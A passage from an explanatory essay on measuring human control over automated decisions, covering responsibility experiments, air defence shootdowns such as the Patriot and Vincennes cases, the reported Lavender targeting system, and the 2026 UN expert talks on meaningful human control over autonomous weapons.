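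The predictions are useful to a designer. In Douer and Meyer's example, a rational person scores below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is and shares her priorities, even though she makes every final decision. But the model ignores time, so it can give the same score to a person who must approve each action and one who can only veto it, even though a person who responds too slowly would let the action go ahead only in the second case.

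### Measured and felt responsibility

In 2019 Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students in a simulated factory. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a batch of mostly shorter, intact items or mostly longer, defective ones. A red or green light showed how the machine had classified it. For half the students, the two batches overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with both a poor machine and a good one, and afterwards rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

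| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted ResQu | Measured ResQu | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students of low ability had a good machine. These students overrated themselves, and their influence was 46 per cent instead of the predicted 12, which made the results worse. The students and the machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to obey the light. A regulator who judged human involvement by influence alone would count their higher influence as an improvement.

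In a second experiment, 30 students of low ability used the neutral and biased inspection machines described above. Their measured influence rose from 43 per cent with the neutral machine to 85 per cent with the biased one, and their felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. They rated the biased machine's ability much lower, although it was just as sensitive as the neutral one. They were right to discount its red light, but they also gave too little weight to its green light, which was correct 99 per cent of the time.

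In both experiments, students' sense of their contribution closely followed their measured influence, but it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which few clerks do.

People seem to judge their contribution less well in open-ended work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced who had introduced each requirement in 638 real conversations between people and AI models. The models accounted for 11 to 26 per cent of goal shaping, but substantially more of the detailed requirements. In a separate study, participants who saw this kind of analysis of their own work changed their ratings of their contribution by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. An investigator should therefore not rely on the clerk's estimate of how much she decides.

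### Choosing a measure, and measuring upstream

The right measure depends on what the person is there to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three ways for human oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. Researchers can test error detection by planting errors, and test joint performance by comparing the pair with each member alone. Neither test shows whether someone could take over in an emergency, which requires a simulator or a drill.

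| Measure | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with each member alone | Whether combining them improves results | Who changed a particular outcome |
| Override rate | How often the person departs from the machine | Whether she was right to |
| Planted-error test | How many errors of the chosen kinds she catches | How she would do with other kinds, or with cases she never sees |
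| ResQu | How much the machine leaves undecided | Whether the person settles the rest on purpose |

All four measures are averages over many cases, but an investigator may have to explain one refusal on 3 March. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) suggests a test for systems in which an AI decides most cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person. The test is whether a person deciding without the AI would have made the same mistake. If not, the paper holds the AI responsible together with whoever designed the rule for referring cases. The test is useful even to an investigator who doesn't accept that a machine can be responsible, because it leads her to a designer who would never appear in a log of overrides.

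The four measures in the table also take as given the decisions made earlier in the process. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how need becomes a predicted cost, and merit a score, before anyone makes a final choice. The tester who plants errors in the benefit office will probably use the office's own rules to decide what counts as an error. By those rules, a refusal at 58 points is correct if the program added up the points properly. The clerk could catch every planted error without affecting whether 60 is a fair threshold or whether the points measure need at all.

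An analyst can measure the manager's influence as well, by changing his decision and keeping everything else the same. She could rerun last year's 1,000 applications with a threshold of 55. If 120 applicants scored between 55 and 60, the lower threshold would remove 120 marks for refusal, while a clerk with Maria's override rate changes 20 decisions a year.

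## Applying the checks to air defence and AI-assisted targeting

Air defence systems track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Their crews usually have the authority to hold fire, but may have only seconds to use it. After some crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, official inquiries published enough detail for an outsider to work out who could have prevented the shootdowns.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied several of these shootdowns and catalogued 28 air defence systems. Engineers automated many such systems from the 1970s because low-flying anti-ship missiles gave crews too little time to respond. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts argue that each added feature has moved operators further from controlling the weapon towards watching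 it. In their view, armed forces have come to accept this smaller role without openly deciding to.

The catalogue is a weak guide to who controls any particular shot. Bode and Watts built it from public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and describe the entries as indicative. The word "autonomous" in such material may mean only that a battery can work without a link to other units. A list of features also can't show the rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may use force. The case studies are more informative about control, but they all cover failures, so they can't show how often crews stop a wrong shot.

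### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, partly by how it flies. The crew see the classification as a symbol on a screen. The battery can also send a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

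The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The track seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery queried it and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence.

The operators could have held fire, and the board thought this would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But they had no good way to tell that the symbol was wrong, and if it had been right, they could have been killed while waiting. Other people's choices and one technical fault had put them in this position.

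| Settled before the crew saw the symbol | Effect on the crew's decision | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have | A descending Tornado met the criteria | Whoever set or approved the criteria |
| Instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | The crew had little practice at spotting false alarms | The US Army |
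| The battery was operating while its communications equipment was still on the way from the US | The crew had a poor picture of other air traffic | Whoever put the battery into operation |
| The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq | The crew had one less way to recognise a friendly aircraft | Unclear, since the poor communications may have kept the codes from arriving |
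| The Tornado's transponder had a fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit | The battery's query got no answer | The transponder's designers, who could have added a warning |
| The route home took no account of where the Patriots were | The Tornado flew where a battery might engage it | The airspace planners |

The crew had control in little more than name. They had the authority and the means to hold fire, and perhaps enough time, but lacked the knowledge to use them well. Similarly, the airmen had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but they could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed.

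The summary does not fully answer the question in the table's last column. It refers to "the criteria programmed into the Patriot computer", which the board considered too broad, but does not identify who chose them. An investigator would want to know, because whoever chose the criteria could have prevented the computer from classifying any descending jet as a missile.

The American account drew a narrower boundary, at least in public. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. On the same day, the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder. Both accounts clear the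 crew, but the American one gives the failure of British equipment as the only cause.

### What the Army knew

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the US Army's study of why its operators had not been more vigilant. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he reports that a series of prewar tests had shown that the system sometimes put tracks in the wrong category. The Army therefore had the information the crew needed most, but it did not reach operator training or the units' procedures.

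After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the job. Bode and Watts note that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado. They trace the Army's confidence partly to Patriot's publicised success in 1991, when, according to official figures, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the share at less than 9 per cent.

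In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers saying that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, which was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Designers could reasonably let a computer run that battle, since few friendly aircraft would be there and the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that its operators had few chances to influence the computer's reasoning in automatic mode; they could let it run or stop it.

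Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. But the British board and a US advisory panel reached similar conclusions about training and trust, so the case doesn't depend on his account alone.

### An order to get ready

Patriot has two modes, which roughly correspond to levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

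After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted people to recheck targets before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but told units to put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could select a target but not fire at it. No missile would launch unless someone took the launchers off standby, which seems like a clear gain in human control.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

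The officer decisively influenced the launch but did not intend it. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment made a similar mistake when they approved an instruction without noticing what else the automation would do with it. In the officer's case, the commanders had added a safeguard, but releasing it also triggered the launch. An investigator should ask whether anyone had warned the officers who used the safeguard about this.

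Accounts differ on what the system had detected. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. If so, the main fault lay in identifying aircraft. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false missile track, and nobody had misidentified the jet. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Better identification would not have prevented the launch in that case, and we should look for whoever could have dealt with the interference.

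An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the missile after launch, which operators can do while it is in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight. Whether the officer had real control in those seconds depends on what the screens showed, but the Army's inquiry reports are classified.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a US advisory panel, cautions in the published summary of its classified report that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. It also describes a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery. Bode and Watts add that the battery had locked its radar onto the pilot's F-16.

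The panel's figures help explain why trusting the system seemed sensible. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and US Patriots shot down two of them, or one in about 20,000. By that measure, the system hardly ever made a mistake. But US units fired only 11 times, nine times at real ballistic missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. A crew with a hostile symbol on the screen needed this second figure, two in 11, which nobody could have calculated before the war. The panel concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

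After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A controller with a wider view of the air traffic had to approve each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the war. It made friendly aircraft safer, and losing Patriot did no harm because Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

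Bode and Watts suggest that Patriot had in practice become the "ultimate decision-maker". That description fits the later F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case, because a computer launched the missile at the F/A-18 without anyone meaning it to. According to the British summary, the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado, but the summary does not specify the mode, and Hawley implies that units were already using automatic mode. An investigator would have to establish the mode before deciding whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. In either case, saying "the machine decided" leaves out the officers who chose the mode and the people who set the criteria.

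### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles, and no cruiser with Aegis had been in combat before. Bode and Watts reconstruct the event from the Pentagon's investigation and later studies.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots were probably not monitoring those channels and did not reply. The captain then received a report that the aircraft was descending, which made an attack seem more likely, but Aegis correctly showed it climbing. He decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar.

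Saying "the machine decided" would be wrong here. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgement. They had the correct altitude in front of them, and the ship would not have fired a missile without the captain's decision.

The frigate *Sides* was nearby and had the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane, and its specialists identified the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. This is good evidence that the data did not force the decision to fire. The comparison is imperfect because the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle and probably under more pressure.

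An inquiry that stopped at "human error" would still miss part of the explanation. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131 to match the one used by the *Sides*. The number 4474 went to a US Navy jet that was landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft, which Bode and Watts think probably explains the false report that the airliner was descending. An officer whose job included checking such reports could have caught the mistake by looking at the display, but did not.

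The joint view works well in this case because the failure came from the interaction between Aegis and the sailors. The computer changed a label that the sailors were using to talk to one another.

An analyst can take this view and still say who controlled what. The captain controlled the decision to fire, and Aegis's designers controlled whether the crew would notice a new track number. Senior commanders had loosened the rules of engagement after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, killing 37 sailors. They expected captains who believed they were threatened to act aggressively. Nobody can know whether the captain would have held fire if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing, and some other details remain in dispute.

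Some analysts describe the *Vincennes* as a case of too little trust in a machine, and the Patriot shootdowns as cases of too much. Advice to be more sceptical of computers might have saved the Tornado, but would have been bad for the crew of the *Vincennes*. In both cases the crew needed a quick way to check one particular fact. After a seven-year research project, the US Navy changed Aegis's displays to remove obvious sources of error.

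Better displays have not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. The US Navy published its investigation a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the 152-page report as a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. As in the Tornado inquiry, the causes in this summary begin well before the shootdown.

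### Two airliners and an incomplete record

Investigators know less about who controlled two later shootdowns. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of weapon, and an international team traced the launcher's route from Russia and back. A Buk launcher normally works with a command vehicle and a large separate radar, but this one operated alone. Its crew therefore probably knew little more than a target's height and speed, and had no link to civilian air traffic control.

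Whoever sent the launcher out alone took away the crew's best means of recognising an airliner. The public evidence does not establish which mode the launcher was in or how much training the crew had.

Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq. An Iranian commander said the operator had received several warnings of cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for one, and tried to get permission to fire but couldn't get through. The operator had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's leaders blamed the shootdown on human error.

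Bode and Watts infer which mode the system was in from the mistake the commander described. Airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the computer should not have confused them, so if the account is true, a person probably did. That would mean the operator chose to fire, but with almost no time and nobody to ask. However, the account comes from the organisation that fired the missile, and it attributes the mistake to that organisation's most junior member.

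### Lavender

In air defence, an incoming missile largely determines how long the crew has to check. Armies also use software to propose people and buildings to attack, but in those cases the army mostly decides how much time to allow for checking.

The best-known account of such a system is Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. They described Lavender as a program that scores nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Early in the war it had reportedly marked about 37,000 people.

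One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. In a planted-error test that added 100 civilian men to the list, an officer who checked only for sex would approve them all.

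If the accounts are accurate, the officer had only nominal control over deciding whether a target was a militant, and the important choices came earlier. According to the article, the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Officers also said that the program calculated the scores but the army set the threshold, which determined the number of targets, and that commanders allowed strikes on low-ranking militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

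The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The army's denial contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender is, but not directly their account of the 20 seconds, because officers under pressure can do almost no independent examination even when a rule requires it. The nuclear plant with a "covert work system" had the same kind of gap between its rules and how people worked. The army's statement is evidence of the authority analysts had on paper, and the interviews are evidence of how some of them used it.

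The interviews have serious limits. Six people who were willing to talk to a critical magazine may not be typical, and readers can't check where they worked or what they saw. *The Guardian* published their accounts on the same day, but from the same six interviews, so its report is not independent confirmation. But the officers spoke from direct experience, and several described their own conduct in unflattering terms. Their testimony is reasonable evidence that such approvals happened, but not of how common they were, how long they continued or which strikes resulted from them.

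The army's records could settle much of this. An investigator would ask for the time spent on each approval, the share of names that officers rejected, and a list of every change to the threshold and who ordered it. She should also ask what happened between approval and attack, because the pilot who drops the bomb may know as little about the target as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot did.

### Weapons that look for their own targets

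Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) reviews air defence systems, AI programs that support targeting decisions, and loitering munitions, which are drones that hover over an area, find a target and explode on hitting it. Humans still help operate all three, for example by authorising particular attacks, but Bode finds that the speed and complexity of the work, and the need to supervise several linked systems at once, reduce the quality of their control.

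At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, which became familiar through the war in Ukraine and the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. Current models include software to identify, track and select targets. Most manufacturers say that a human approves or supervises each attack, but many also hint that their weapons could attack without one. Public sources are therefore fairly good evidence of what software these weapons carry, but much weaker evidence of who or what selects a target in a given attack.

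Accounts differ on whether a human controls the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, when it attacks. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Before the report, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

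The advertisement suggests that the Kargu-2 could attack by itself, but doesn't prove that the drone did so in Libya. STM's reply describes how operators are supposed to use the drone, and STM may not know how a customer used it. To find out who chose the targets, an investigator would need the drones' settings and flight records, or a witness who was at the controls.

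## Judging claims of meaningful human control over weapons

STM says that an operator carries out every Kargu-2 mission. Even if true, this may reveal little about who controls the drone, because an operator can carry out a mission without choosing or even seeing the target. Campaigners and diplomats therefore ask for meaningful human control, which means that people actually control the use of force rather than only nominally. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British disarmament organisation that in 2013 began calling for such control over individual attacks.

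Three years later, Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the reasoning to diplomats at a UN meeting. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without knowing what is going on, doesn't have substantive control.

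An army can satisfy the first premise by putting a soldier at every launcher, but the second is harder. The officers who said they approved each of Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds did little more than press a button.

Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept together. They leave open whether people should control the weapon itself or the wider situation, and how much control designers can program into a machine. They do list four things that strengthen human control over any technology:

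- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
- A person acts in time, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

An investigator can check most of this list. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for instance, lacked accurate information about how often the computer misclassified aircraft. But parts of the list are vague. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another machine. Accountability also differs in kind from the other items, because fear of a court martial may make a soldier more careful but won't give her better radar information.

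### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if they can respond to reasons and the actions are truly their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
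- Tracing: the outcome leads back to at least one person who understood, or could have understood, what the system might do, and who knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for it.

Suppose an army engineer buries an anti-vehicle mine in a road to stop enemy tanks, and she doesn't want to kill civilians. Her reasons call for an explosion under a tank but not under a school bus. The mine responds only to weight, and a bus is heavy enough to set it off, so it fails the tracking condition. It easily passes the tracing condition, because the engineer knows how the mine works, that a bus could trigger it, and that she will have to answer for putting it there.

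Now suppose the army replaces the mine with a roadside launcher that has a camera and a program that recognises vehicles. In trials it fires at tanks, spares buses and ambulances, and holds fire when a tank's crew climb out with their hands up. It passes the tracking condition, at least in the situations the testers tried. But the soldier who switches it on has heard only that it is a "smart mine". The programmers know how it recognises a tank, but assume the army will work out where it is safe to use. The official who bought it never saw the test results. The launcher fails the tracing condition if nobody else in the project was better placed to understand it and its likely effects.

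An evaluator can test tracking by changing a fact that should matter, such as the type of vehicle, and seeing whether the weapon behaves differently. To test tracing, she has to interview the people who approved, bought or used the weapon and find out what they had learned before doing so.

A weapon could pass the tracking and tracing tests with nobody watching it or able to stop it. If the engineer fully understood the launcher, she could switch it on and drive away, and it would still pass. If control means being able to stop an outcome on purpose, she would lose it when she left. Some people will see passing without supervision as a strength of the account, because it explains how someone can control a fast machine. Others will think it shows that tracking and tracing aren't enough.

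People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant. The engineer wants to let the bus through, but her commander may want to close the road to all traffic, and the simple mine would serve his purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require moral reasons, which excludes an openly criminal purpose but doesn't settle how much risk to a bus is acceptable when tanks are expected.

### The operator or the whole process

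Ekelhof looks for control across the whole targeting process. Examining only the F-16 pilot misses the people who settled most of the attack before take-off. For the roadside launcher, this approach would lead to the people who tested the recognition program, chose the road and wrote the rules of use.

Bode and Watts think the decisive place is the point of use, where an operator and a weapon interact over a specific target. They set three conditions for the operator:

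- Functional understanding: she knows how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong.
- Situational understanding: she knows enough about what is happening around her, such as whether airliners use the area.
- The capacity to question the machine: she can examine its conclusion instead of simply trusting it, which takes time and usually a second source of information.

The shootdowns are good evidence for their view. The decisions people made about Patriot before the war did not amount to control over the shot at the Tornado, because the crew met none of the three conditions well.

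But the crew failed the conditions largely because of those earlier decisions. To meet Bode and Watts's conditions, a state would therefore have to make most of its changes at that earlier stage, which Ekelhof focuses on. Roff and Moyes combine the two concerns. They want human control over each attack, and argue that a state can't secure it without also attending to design beforehand and accountability afterwards.

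The two views lead to different conclusions when the process is well run but the operator is poorly informed. The F-16 pilot, who can't see the compound, fails at least the condition of situational understanding. On Ekelhof's view, the bombing may still be under human control if the people who chose and checked the target did their work properly. Her view is convincing while their information is current, but much less convincing once it may be out of date.

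### Deciding everything before activation

Some governments go further and argue that people can exercise all the necessary control before they switch a weapon on. This became a central dispute in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish three years of work on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial transcript, made by speech recognition, of one afternoon's debate on human control.

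The delegates were discussing a draft that allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates.

Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. None of these requires continuous supervision. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which a person can't call off the attack, though a weapon with its own sensors might still be able to abort.

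These are strong arguments against constant human supervision, but Ireland's proposal stated plainly that constant direct control was unnecessary, as Pakistan's delegate noted. Sri Lanka's delegate did want real-time control and called the word "indirect" a legal loophole.

Norway's delegate took a position between these. A judgement before activation may be enough in some cases, but the laws of war require constant care to spare civilians, so a fresh judgement is needed when circumstances change. If the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

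Pakistan's delegate also warned that a commander could satisfy the draft text by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whether or not she could restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A careful commander without capacity has only nominal control over what happens after activation.

How long an earlier judgement remains valid depends on what might change. Suppose the engineer is right at eight in the morning that only military vehicles are using the road, and there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that civilian traffic will return. The chance that it has returned is about 6 per cent after six hours and about 52 per cent after three days. The engineer's first judgement may be good enough if the launcher switches itself off after six hours, but if it stays on for three days, somebody needs to watch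 the road and be able to turn it off.

Limits on time and area can therefore replace some supervision, as can a limit on the number of attacks. Norway's delegate wanted the text to mention the limit on attacks because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a few attacks can't stray far from what its commander intended.

### Claiming control that nobody exercises

A state can most easily make an empty claim of meaningful human control if everyone accepts that control before activation is enough. It then only has to show that someone judged the attack lawful, and a signed form is usually sufficient. The form doesn't show whether anyone could act when the bus appeared.

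A ministry could misuse Ekelhof's view to make an empty claim of human control. It could truthfully say that dozens of people worked on an attack, even if each of them relied on a check that someone else was supposed to make. Ekelhof avoids this by identifying who decides what at each phase. This makes the claim testable, and a ministry that refers only to its "robust targeting process" leaves it out.

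Bode and Watts's conditions make an empty claim of meaningful human control harder to sustain, because an evaluator can test in a simulator whether the operator catches planted errors. But a state could train an operator very well and then give her only six seconds to decide. It could also use her presence to draw attention away from whoever set the criteria.

To judge a claim of control, it helps to take one attack and list the ways it could hit the wrong target. The evaluator then asks who could notice each error and whether they could prevent the harm in time. For the roadside launcher, assuming that the engineer has a camera feed and a remote switch, part of the list might look like this:

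| Possible error | Who could notice | Could they prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The program mistakes a tractor for a tank | The testers, before delivery | Yes, by rejecting the program or restricting where the army uses it |
| Civilian traffic returns to the road | The engineer, if she is watching the feed | Yes, if she switches the launcher off before a vehicle comes into range |
| A tank crew surrender in a way the program doesn't recognise | The engineer, if she happens to be watching | Probably not, if the launcher fires within seconds |

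This method uses both views. The first error is under upstream control, the second is under control at the point of use, and nobody controls the third. The army could reduce the risk by requiring the engineer to approve each shot. Otherwise it should admit that its claim of human control doesn't cover surrendering soldiers.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses its own wording. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

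The American formula uses "judgment" instead of "control" and "appropriate" instead of "meaningful". The change to "judgment" matters because a person can exercise judgment before activating a weapon and be unable to act on it later. In earlier UN talks, American officials explained that judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. The word "appropriate" lets the required level of judgment vary with the weapon and the mission.

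A good argument for this flexibility is that the captain of a ship under missile attack may show excellent judgement by switching the defences to automatic. But the formula sets no minimum level of judgement that an outsider could check against, and the department that uses the weapons decides what is appropriate. The directive also requires testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. Outsiders can check those requirements more easily than the formula, provided the department releases the records.

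At the September talks, the US delegate said the rules on attacks always require three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Other measures, such as cancelling an attack or switching the weapon off, would apply only as far as feasible.

The US delegate wanted stricter language on one point. The draft asked that the people responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the delegate objected that they must actually do so, not just be able to. Pakistan's delegate had worried about the opposite case, a commander who takes care but lacks the ability. A sound test of control would have to cover both cases.

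China's position sounds stricter than the American one but was often more permissive on the details. Its delegate wanted human control to be the core of the text, with judgment as a part of it. But he or she had concerns about listing limits on a weapon's scale of operation, duration and area, and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. The delegate also wanted designers to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Both countries' delegates objected to a provision that only a human may execute or authorise substantial changes to a weapon's mission after activation. An evaluator who compared only the words "control" and "judgment" would misjudge how far apart the two countries were.

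### What the experts agreed

The draft that states brought to the September session referred to "human judgment and control" and listed ways to put this into practice. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises them as a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only a human can change the targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

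During the session the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", and delegates argued at length about the order. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might be read as meaning that a machine could control itself. Britain's delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs, and warned against focusing on a single point in a weapon's life.

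Belgium's delegate recalled that even the old phrase was a compromise for countries that had wanted "meaningful human control". The UN disarmament office's programme of side events (UNODA, 2026) included a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The chair made another small change that affects Bode and Watts's first condition. According to the United Nations' transcript, he introduced a revised draft on 3 September and explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon's use and effects, so the text would ensure only that these can be understood. A manual that the operator has never read might satisfy the new wording, but Bode and Watts's condition requires the operator to have learned what is in it.

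The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them and sets out relevant measures. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

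States had already begun to interpret the wording in their own ways. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia's delegate later argued that each state should decide which forms and methods of control to use. If a state may both choose the method and judge whether it is adequate, other states will struggle to challenge its claim of human control.

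The report may be more useful for deciding which weapons need scrutiny. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Just before final adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the Kargu-2 would count as autonomous if it can find and attack targets by itself, even if an operator has carried out every mission so far.

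### The Red Cross position

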